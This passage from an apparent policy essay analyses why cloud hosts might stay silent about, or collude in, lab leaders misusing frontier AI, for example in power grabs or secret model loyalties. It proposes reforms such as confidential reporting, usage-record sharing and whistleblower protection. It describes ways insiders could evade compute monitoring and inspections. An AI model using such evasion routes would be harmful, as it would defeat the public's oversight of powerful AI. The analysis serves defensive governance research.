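If the owner can see every payment among the three, a fixed wage for the engineer solves the problem, because the engineer then has no reason to lie. But suppose the worker can pay the engineer secretly and would lose a $100 bonus if the engineer reported faults. The worker can offer the engineer $50 to report none, which leaves both $50 better off. To outbid the worker, the owner would have to pay the engineer more than $100 for an honest report. In Tirole's most extreme case, where the owner has no other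 information about quality, the engineer becomes useless to the owner.

When a lab's leaders are the ones misusing its AI, the public is the owner, the lab is the worker and the hyperscaler is the supervisor. The public pays the hyperscaler nothing for an honest report, and by the earlier figures, reporting would cost it money. The lab's leaders might therefore not have to offer it anything extra to stay silent.

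Tirole expects most secret deals to involve favours rather than money. A lab could reward its host by renewing a contract early, ordering more capacity than it needs, or letting the host try a new model before anyone else, all of which look like ordinary business. He also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to keep, because each side can return a favour later. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, for example, runs until 2036.

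A deal may not need a payment. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told management little. Cloud engineers who work with a lab's staff every day might do the same out of loyalty.

An exception in Tirole's theory seems to favour equity stakes. A supervisor who bears all the gains and losses from the work has nobody left to cheat. A large stake moves a hyperscaler towards that position when an employee steals from the lab. But it doesn't help when the lab's leaders are harming the public, because even a hyperscaler that owned the whole lab could gain by hiding harm that other people bear.

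The lab could also make its offer before there is anything to report. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover a worker who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Similarly, a lab might sign a larger contract if its host promises not to study its usage records. Because an honest lab that feared espionage could ask for the same clause, this deal is easier to arrange than a false report and much easier to defend afterwards.

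A hyperscaler's employee can join in the misuse without the company's involvement. For example, a lab engineer who steals chip time might pay a technician at the hyperscaler to relabel the job. Both companies would then be victims, and the hyperscaler would want to catch the technician as much as the lab would want to catch the engineer.

### What a hyperscaler would gain beyond its licence

Giving insiders substantial help would be dangerous for a hyperscaler, so it would want something valuable in return. The obvious reward is the lab's best AI, but Microsoft already has extensive rights to OpenAI's.

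Under its October 2025 terms with OpenAI, Microsoft can use the lab's models and products through 2032. With "appropriate safety guardrails", this includes models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI can roughly match people across most kinds of work. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods it uses to develop models. These research rights cover models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, which is unusual access for an outside company. They last through 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

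Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress, an apparent reference to the old clause about AGI, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether they still end when a panel confirms AGI.

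If they do, Microsoft could lose its right to OpenAI's internal models just as those models became most useful for gaining power. A secret deal with OpenAI's leaders could preserve that access. It could also give Microsoft a version of the models without guardrails, or restore some of the exclusivity it gave up in April.

A licence is also of little use for a model that Microsoft doesn't know exists. Microsoft couldn't ask for it, and leaders who were hiding a powerful system would not hand it over just because a contract required it. By joining in, Microsoft would get the system itself. It would also get benefits that no licence covers, such as money or political influence from a rigged election.

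However, Microsoft has other ways to obtain strong AI. Since October 2025, it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, the October terms limited how much computing it could use, but that limit was well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Because Microsoft can lawfully build or license almost everything it needs, it has little reason to risk prosecution for the rest.

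Less is public about Amazon's and Google's rights to Anthropic's technology. The partnerships that the Federal Trade Commission studied involved sharing intellectual property related to the labs' models, along with some financial and training data, according to *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

Amazon and Google have also had legitimate early access to a powerful Anthropic model. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, describes Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies, including Google and Amazon's cloud business, privileged access to Anthropic's Mythos model to defend important computer systems. This doesn't give them Anthropic's weights or permission to use the model for anything else, but it does reduce what they would gain from a secret arrangement. Google probably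 has the least to gain, because it builds frontier models of its own.

### Why a deal would be hard to make and keep

Joining in would cost a hyperscaler far more than silence if anyone found out. Suppose there is a 50% chance of exposure, and criminal charges and lost customers would then cost it $300 billion. That is an expected loss of $150 billion, compared with $18 billion for a company that knew of the misuse and said nothing. Let G be how much better off the hyperscaler would be after a successful scheme as a member than as a bystander. It gains by joining only if:

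hG > $150 billion − $18 billion = $132 billion

G would have to exceed $1.32 trillion if the scheme had a 10% chance of success, $264 billion if it had a 50% chance, and about $147 billion if it had a 90% chance. So a hyperscaler has little reason to join a scheme at the start, but it may be tempted once the scheme looks likely to succeed. A successful leader might also be able to prevent any prosecution, which would make joining late even more attractive. A company that has stayed silent until then is the most likely to be tempted, because it can still join and already has something to hide.

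A hyperscaler's help gets harder to keep secret as it gets more useful. To supply a large number of unrecorded chips, the company would need the cooperation of people who plan capacity, run the buildings and keep the accounts. If 40 people knew and each had an independent 3% chance of talking, the chance of a leak would be about 70%.

AI could reduce that number, just as Forethought expects it to reduce the number of people needed for a coup. The forum post on Mythos makes a related point that hacking now takes fewer people and less expertise. A hyperscaler that automated its data centres could likewise hide a project from most of its own staff. But a lab leader with such capable AI would also need fewer allies, and the hyperscaler mainly has its machines to offer, which the lab already rents.

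Neither side could enforce the other's promises in court. This may not matter for small favours, since a lab that breaks its word about an early renewal can expect no more of them. A seizure of power is different because the gains come only after it succeeds. By then, the lab's leader would no longer need the hyperscaler and might control the police and the courts. The leader would have no reason to share the gains, since the hyperscaler could no longer take them away.

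The hyperscaler could demand that the AI systems answer to both parties, to protect itself. But it would have to trust the lab's engineers to build that joint loyalty, and the scheme depends on those same engineers being able to hide loyalties from people who inspect the model. The hyperscaler could also keep physical control of the chips and threaten to switch them off. That threat would work only until the leader moved the systems elsewhere or sent soldiers to the data centre.

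Other hosts make the bargain harder still. If Anthropic's leaders favoured Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have a strong reason to expose them, and each might have usage records that could help prove the misuse. Including all three would mean dividing the gains, trusting many more people, and getting three competitors to agree on who would hold power afterwards.

A lab leader who seized power might see a hyperscaler that had helped as a threat, because it would know how the leader had gained power and would own machines that the new government depended on. The leader might then nationalise the company or have its executives arrested, so a hyperscaler's leadership is unlikely to join a lab's leaders in a coup from the beginning. It is much more plausible that a hyperscaler would do smaller favours for smaller schemes, because the two companies could keep trading favours for years.

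### Knowledge as leverage

A hyperscaler could also use what it knows to get better terms from the lab, without reporting the scheme or helping with it. American federal law makes it a crime to demand something valuable in return for not reporting a federal offence, so a sensible executive would not put the demand in writing. But a hint could be enough. If a manager mentioned during talks about a new contract that some recent jobs had been hard to identify, the lab's leaders might offer better terms.

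Suppose the hyperscaler could earn an extra $10 billion this way if the misuse is real. At a 10% chance, the expected gain is $1 billion, which cuts the cost of silence from $1.8 billion to $0.8 billion, leaving hH aside. The threshold at which the company acts rises from $67 billion to $77 billion. The hyperscaler would now be earning income from the misuse, and would lose it if the misuse stopped.

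A better-intentioned company could use the same leverage to end the misuse. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, but its executives could threaten to go to the independent directors unless a co-founder stopped a project and resigned. This might work faster than a formal complaint. It would also give Amazon's executives private power over a frontier lab, and nobody outside could check what else they asked for.

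A hyperscaler's leverage weakens once the company has used it for profit. If Microsoft accepted a generous contract after hinting at what it knew, the lab's leaders would have evidence that Microsoft knew and took something for its silence. A later report would expose Microsoft as well as the lab. Each side could ruin the other, so Microsoft would find it harder to refuse when the leaders asked for a favour in return, such as deleting old usage records. To an outsider, the deal would still look like a large customer renewing its contract early.

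## Ways to change the incentives

In the payoff model, a hyperscaler loses D if it acts on a true suspicion and F if it acts on a false one. It loses E if outsiders later learn that it kept silent, which has probability x, and its expected loss from the misuse itself is hH. A reform can reduce the losses from acting by lowering D or F, or increase the expected loss from silence by raising x or E.

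With the invented figures for the leadership case, acting costs the hyperscaler $8.5 billion, and staying silent costs it $1.8 billion plus a tenth of hH. A reform has to close most or all of that $6.7 billion gap before a hyperscaler that counts only its own losses would report a lab's leaders.

### When it makes sense to hold a gatekeeper liable

The most obvious reform is to punish hyperscalers that let misuse happen. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, calls this gatekeeper liability, which applies to private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He proposed four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full: (1) the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties can't deter it; (2) gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in; (3) gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably,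 even if the wrongdoer would rather use someone else; and (4) the law can make gatekeepers detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A lab leader's attempt to seize power easily meets the first condition, because a leader who succeeds may control the courts. An engineer's theft of chip time doesn't, because the lab can fire the engineer and the police can arrest them. The attempt to seize power also meets the second condition, and the theft again does not. A hyperscaler already has good reasons to warn a lab about a thief, but under the model it has little reason to report the lab's leaders.

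Hyperscalers do worst on the third condition. OpenAI and Anthropic each have several hosts, and a lab leader turned away by Amazon could try Google. Scarce capacity would slow the move, but a small project might need only a few thousand chips. A rule would therefore have to cover every large compute provider. Reviewing usage metadata is cheap, but searching a lab's code and data would not be.

The third condition matters less if the law requires a hyperscaler only to report suspected misuse. Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long relationship. A frontier lab would pass any simple test a bouncer could apply, and a chaperone would need to understand the lab's confidential research. A whistleblower needs only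 a reasonable suspicion and somewhere to report it, and the report is still useful if the lab then moves the project to another host.

### Why bigger penalties are not enough

Penalties for silence raise E. If nothing else changes and the hyperscaler ignores H, they have to raise it until the expected cost of silence matches the cost of acting:

0.1 × 0.3 × E = $8.5 billion

E ≈ $283 billion

That is $223 billion more than in the original example, or about six times Microsoft's net profit in the September 2026 quarter. Real penalties are far smaller. JPMorgan paid Madoff's victims $1.7 billion. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers, mentions an $85 million fine on HSBC for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. The largest penalty Huang mentions, about $780 million, was for Lafarge, a cement company that pleaded guilty to conspiring to support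 terrorist groups.

A very large penalty would also give the company more reason not to look for misuse. In the original example, noticing a 10% chance of misuse costs the company $1.8 billion, because it chooses to stay silent. With E at $283 billion, noticing the same chance costs it $8.5 billion whatever it does, so not noticing is worth almost five times as much to the company.

Early internet companies faced a similar choice about whether to screen what users posted. Zittrain recounts two American cases about users' defamatory posts. In 1991, the online service CompuServe escaped liability because the court wrongly believed the company could not screen uploads. In 1995, another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy did screen posts. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to screen less to avoid liability. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision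 the following year.

One remedy is to penalise a hyperscaler for misuse on its machines whether or not it knew, and to reduce the penalty if it had been checking. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a system of this kind, with high penalties that are reduced for firms that do compliance work. They were comparing ways to hold companies liable for misconduct, not ways to regulate hosts, but the idea also applies to hosts. If the fine were $50 billion, cut to $5 billion for a hyperscaler that had reviewed its records and reported anything it couldn't explain, a company that never checked would owe the full $50 billion even if it knew nothing of the misuse. The $5 billion would still be harsh on a company that checked and found nothing unusual, as might happen if the misuse was a secret loyalty, so a fairer version would reduce its fine to zero.

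Huang adds a reason to prefer reporting over blocking when misuse is hard to detect. If the authorities catch few wrongdoers but punish them severely, a gatekeeper with a duty to block misconduct has less reason to try, because the authorities will rarely discover its failures either. A gatekeeper with a duty to report also has less reason to try, but the severe punishment offsets this to some extent by making each report a stronger deterrent. Insider misuse at a lab would probably fit Huang's scenario, since it would be rare, hidden and severely punished if discovered.

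### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government adapt banks' identity checks for compute providers. The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, which the government would review periodically as training methods improved. Providers would verify these customers, keep records, look for signs of fraud and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the government could require providers to deny service to particular customers.

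The identity checks, like the Commerce Department's draft rule, would do almost nothing about insider misuse. The high-risk profiles could be more useful. A profile might, for example, cover any job above a certain size that isn't in the plan the lab gave to the regulator. A hyperscaler that reports a match is following a rule and does not have to accuse anyone. The lab's leaders would find it harder to treat the report as a betrayal, so both D and F would fall.

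But Egan and Heim aimed the scheme mainly at Chinese companies using American chips through the cloud and at developers of dangerous new models. They limited it to the computing used to develop AI, not to run finished models. Much insider misuse would involve running an existing model, so a version aimed at insiders would have to count that computing too, with a higher threshold to avoid covering many ordinary businesses.

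They also suggested that the scheme might cover companies that train AI on their own machines. Otherwise, a lab could avoid scrutiny by building a private data centre.

### Four jobs for compute providers

Heim and colleagues go beyond identity checks and propose four roles for compute providers in enforcing AI rules. They designed these roles to help regulators supervise labs, so some would help more than others against misuse by a lab's own insiders.

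| Role | What the provider does | Likely effect on the hyperscaler's choice about a lab's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects model weights and data from theft | Little, and stronger protection may hide misuse |
| Record keeper | Keeps summaries of each customer's computing use | Raises x, because investigators can later see what the hyperscaler could have seen |
| Verifier | Checks a lab's identity and its claims about its models | Lowers F, because the hyperscaler asks as a matter of routine |
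| Enforcer | Restricts computing for labs that break the rules | Lowers D, if the law leaves the hyperscaler no choice |

Record keeping is the cheapest of the four and probably the easiest to require. Heim and colleagues value it partly because it helps establish who was responsible after an incident. If a hyperscaler had to keep several years of records that it could not alter, its executives would know that an investigator might read them. If this raised x from 30% to 50%, the cost of silence would rise from $1.8 billion to $3 billion, which isn't enough on its own.

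The enforcer role would make a threat to cut off a lab more believable. OpenAI's leaders would have less reason to think Microsoft was bluffing if a regulator could order Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to suspend the same project on the same day. Microsoft would still lose the rent, but OpenAI could hardly blame Microsoft for the suspension or punish it by moving to a competitor.

Heim and colleagues want these duties to apply even when the provider and the lab are the same company or close partners, and an AI company should not be able to escape them by calling its computing internal. But the provider and the lab would still have the incentive to collude on false reports that Heim and colleagues warned about, so someone else has to check the provider. In their introduction, they complain that the American and European rules of the time had no practical system of random inspections. Inspections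 could cover the provider's own power and billing records as well as the lab's.

### Separating hosts from labs

A more drastic remedy is independence, which would mean that a company hosting a frontier lab could not own shares in it. In the leadership example, the hyperscaler's 24% stake accounts for $24 billion of D and $36 billion of E. Without the stake, D is $16 billion and E is $24 billion. If F stays at $5 billion, the two sides become:

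Acting: 0.1 × $16 billion + 0.9 × $5 billion = $6.1 billion

Silence: 0.1 × 0.3 × $24 billion = $0.72 billion, plus 0.1hH

After selling its shares, the company acts if hH is more than about $54 billion, compared with $67 billion before. This is a small improvement for such a disruptive reform, because the sale removes much of the company's fear of a later scandal, which is a reason to act, along with its fear of causing one now. Selling the shares helps more when the evidence is good. If the company is certain of the misuse, its threshold falls from $22 billion to about $9 billion.

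It also has a drawback in the rogue employee case, because it removes an owner's reason to look for thieves. And it would do little to change the incentives of a host like Oracle, which depends more on OpenAI's rent than on OpenAI's shares.

Narrower limits on partnerships might work better than a ban on owning shares in labs. A regulator could forbid hosts to take a percentage of a lab's sales, limit how much of a hyperscaler's backlog can come from one lab, or require a hyperscaler to put its investment team and usage reviewers under different managers. With a cap on backlog, a hyperscaler would have less rent to lose in a dispute with any one lab. The cap would also make new data centres harder to finance, so labs and hosts would both oppose it.

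### Confidential reports with legal protection

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes a different arrangement, which the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed for lawyers, accountants and investment banks. These gatekeepers would have to tell a regulator about any client conduct they suspected was wrongful. They would not have to prove anything or stop the deal, and as long as they kept acting in good faith, nobody could hold them liable over the information they provided. Gadinis and Mangels modelled the proposal on rules against money laundering.

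Applied to a hyperscaler, the scheme would let Amazon send a confidential report about a strange job at Anthropic to an independent body. The body would investigate, and Anthropic would not learn who had raised the question. Suppose that this cuts D from $40 billion to $10 billion and F from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. Then:

Acting: 0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $0.5 billion = $1.45 billion

Silence: 0.1 × 0.3 × $60 billion = $1.8 billion

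The company reports even if the misuse would do it no direct harm at all. No penalty has changed.

The weak point of the calculation is the estimate of about $10 billion for D. Confidentiality protects a hyperscaler from retaliation by the lab, so the lab keeps renting from it and paying its bills. But the hyperscaler's shares can still lose value if the investigation leads to a public scandal. That loss was $24 billion, so the estimate assumes that roughly 40% of true reports lead to a public scandal. If all of them did, D would be $24 billion. The table compares the variants in billions of dollars, with p at 10% and x at 30% in each.

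| Reform | D | F | E | The company acts if hH exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 60 | 67 |
| No shares in the lab | 16 | 5 | 24 | 54 |
| Penalties only | 40 | 5 | 283 | 0 |
| Confidential report, 40% end in public | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Confidential report, all end in public | 24 | 0.5 | 60 | 10.5 |
| The same, with higher penalties | 24 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |

Even when the truth always comes out, confidential reporting lowers the threshold from $67 billion to $10.5 billion. Adding $40 billion to E closes the rest of the gap. That increase in the penalty is still enormous, but it is less than a fifth of what would be needed with penalties alone.

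The reporting company's identity might not stay confidential, because few companies can see how Anthropic uses its chips. Anthropic's leaders could guess which of its three hosts had reported them, especially if the investigators asked about a job that ran only on Amazon's chips. The independent body could disguise the source by also asking about unrelated jobs at other hosts, or by opening some inquiries at random.

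Tuch supports the proposal but shows that the immunity is hard to design. His example is an investment bank that helps a company sell shares, suspects fraud and reports it. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the report proves that the bank had noticed warning signs, so it must investigate more thoroughly than if it had said nothing. If they read it broadly, the bank is safe as soon as it reports and has much less reason to keep checking. A hyperscaler would face the same problem. After reporting a job, Microsoft would probably have to keep it running to avoid alerting the suspects. It would need protection for doing so, but it should not be free to ignore everything else the lab did. The protection could be conditional on Microsoft continuing to review the lab's usage and following the body's instructions.

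Tuch also suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to share information, because none of them may suspect anything until they combine what they know. In Anthropic's case, this might reveal that a project that vanished from Google's machines had reappeared on Amazon's. But the three hosts are competitors, so antitrust lawyers would be nervous about them sharing information. Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on what cloud companies may lawfully tell each other. An independent body that received reports from all three could compare them without any host seeing another's information.

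### What happened when banks had to report

Banks have worked under rules like these for decades. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects certain crimes. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer.

Under the rules, FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that receives suspicious activity reports, got about 4.6 million of them in its 2023 financial year, or roughly 12,600 a day. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, covered 19 financial institutions. In 2017 their systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which they filed some 640,000 reports. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

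The institute represents large banks, which would like lighter rules. The 4% figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database and use a report years later without the bank knowing. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, it estimated that about 72% had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

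Banks also file defensively, reporting weak suspicions to protect themselves. The economist Előd Takáts explained why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If a bank faces a large fine for missing a real case and almost no penalty for a useless report, it reports nearly everything. The authorities then can't tell which reports the bank took seriously. Takáts suggested smaller fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

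In the payoff model, too, a moderate penalty produces better reports than a huge one. With D at $10 billion, F at $0.5 billion and E at $60 billion, and leaving out H, a hyperscaler reports once it thinks the chance of misuse is above about 6%. The earlier alarm was right only 4% of the time, so the company would ask a few questions before deciding whether to report. If penalties raised E to $300 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.6%, and the company would forward every alarm without asking questions first.

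Even then, hyperscalers would send far fewer alarms than banks do, because there are very few frontier labs. Suppose 5 labs each rent from 3 hosts. That gives 15 lab-host pairs, or 780 weeks of activity to check each year. At the alarm rates assumed earlier, the hosts would send about 16 raw alarms a year, with one real case every year or two. A small expert team could investigate all 16, but it would find it hard to stay alert when nearly every case turned out to be innocent.

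Banks can also overreact by dropping customers who look risky. Huang points to banks that left Caribbean countries, and explains that a bank may tighten its checks partly to push wrongdoers towards its competitors. The competitors then tighten theirs too, and people with unusual but honest finances lose their accounts. No hyperscaler would drop OpenAI this easily, but it might drop a small lab whose security research looks alarming and whose rent hardly matters.

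A report also achieves nothing if the recipient does not follow it up. Madoff's fraud continued for about a decade after the other bank's report.

### Sharing usage records as a routine

Every month, each hyperscaler could give an independent body a short summary of every frontier lab's use in the same format, with total chip-hours, the rough split between training and running models, and the largest jobs. The hyperscaler would not have to decide whether to report, and it would not be accusing anyone, so its D and F would be close to zero. It would also gain nothing from declining to study its own records, because someone else would study them.

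The body would see more than any one host. It could add up a lab's computing across all its hosts and compare the total with what the lab had declared. If the lab reported three large projects and the records showed four, the body could ask an independent director about the fourth. The records would still reveal almost nothing about what the computing was for, and the body would have the same trouble with false alarms as a hyperscaler.

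The Stored Communications Act would make it easier for a cloud company to share information with a private auditor than with a government agency, unless Congress passed a new law or the lab consented.

Goemans and colleagues report an objection that know-your-customer checks for cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. They add that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud-level monitoring is commercially, technically and legally workable. Monthly summaries avoid the worst of the privacy problem, because they contain no customer content and cover only a handful of very large tenants. A bank or hospital on the same cloud would fall far below the threshold. The labs have a stronger complaint, because a single body would hold records on all of them, which competitors and foreign spies would want. The hosts could reduce the damage from a leak by rounding the figures and delaying them by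 a few weeks, though the delay would make them less useful against an urgent threat.

### A name in the contract

A cloud company and the lab it hosts could agree on part of the solution without a new law. Their contract could name someone outside the lab's management for the host to contact about unexplained use. This could be an independent director or the external auditor that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in the White House accord. The host could then raise a question without appearing to plot against the chief executive.

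In the earlier example of a private approach to a director, a mistaken suspicion cost $1 billion. If a clause like this cut that to $0.2 billion, the expected cost of acting would fall from $1.9 billion to $1.18 billion, less than the cost of silence. If the approach had only a 50% chance of stopping the misuse, the clause would lower the threshold for hH from $20 billion to $5.6 billion.

The clause could also let this person consent, on the lab's behalf, to the host opening files and showing them to the authorities. That would remove two of the main obstacles in a leadership case. The contract could let the host suspend a single job while the contact investigates, without first warning management, which would give it time to hide the evidence.

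Leaders who already had something to hide would resist the clause or nominate a friend. The clause therefore works best if labs sign it while their leaders are honest, and if only the board can change the named person. Hosts also compete for labs, so a host that insisted on the clause might lose business to others.

A regulator could solve that by requiring the clause from everyone. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes American rules that already require companies in other industries to reserve a contractual right to inspect the firms they deal with, and to pressure or punish violators. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators short of money, but warns that bad design would create a large area of unaccountable private power. The danger is acute here because Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with the labs they would be inspecting. A clause that lets the host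 question a named person is safer than one that lets it search the lab.

### Protecting the technician who notices

The reforms above assume that the hyperscaler decides what to do as a company. But an engineer who notices a strange computing job may find that several levels of managers prefer not to pursue it. Whistleblower protection lets that engineer report the job without their approval.

California's law protects some employees of AI developers, but it probably doesn't cover a technician at the cloud company that hosts the developer. Legislators could extend the protection to employees of compute providers and name the independent body as a lawful recipient of their reports. In the earlier example, each person who knew of a suspicion had a 3% chance of telling an outsider. If protection raised that to 6%, the chance of a leak among ten people would rise from 26% to 46%, and the number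 of people needed to push it past two in three would fall from 37 to 18. With the chance of a leak that high, fear of exposure alone would make a company act if it was certain of the misuse.

Executives might respond by telling fewer people. A rule that every unexplained alarm must go to both the security and legal departments would make that harder. Financial rewards for whistleblowers would also help, as they seem to with health-care fraud. But a secret loyalty may leave the government with no money to recover and share with them, so the rewards would have to come from a public fund or from fines.

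### When the recipient is part of the scheme

Every reporting reform depends on who receives the reports, and a lab's leaders might be working with the government. Forethought's scenarios include a head of state who uses loyal AI systems to stay in power. Egan and Heim would place their scheme in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire. That is reasonable for catching foreign hackers, but if the misuse was meant to help the president, a report to the department would warn the conspirators and tell them which company had noticed.

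It would help to send each report to several recipients, such as a regulator, senior legislators from both parties and a private auditor. If each of the three has an independent 20% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But each recipient may also leak. If the chance is 5% for each, the chance that at least one leaks is about 14%, and a leak would expose the hyperscaler and perhaps ruin an innocent lab. The chances also aren't really independent, because a government strong enough to control its regulator might also be able to frighten the auditor.

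A regulator could also abuse the system against a lab it disliked by treating one odd chart as grounds to seize the lab's records. Having several recipients also offers some protection against this, if at least two of them must agree before anyone opens the lab's files or cuts off its chips. Requiring agreement would slow the response to a hacking campaign in progress, so the hyperscaler should keep the right to suspend a single job for a few days while the recipients decide.
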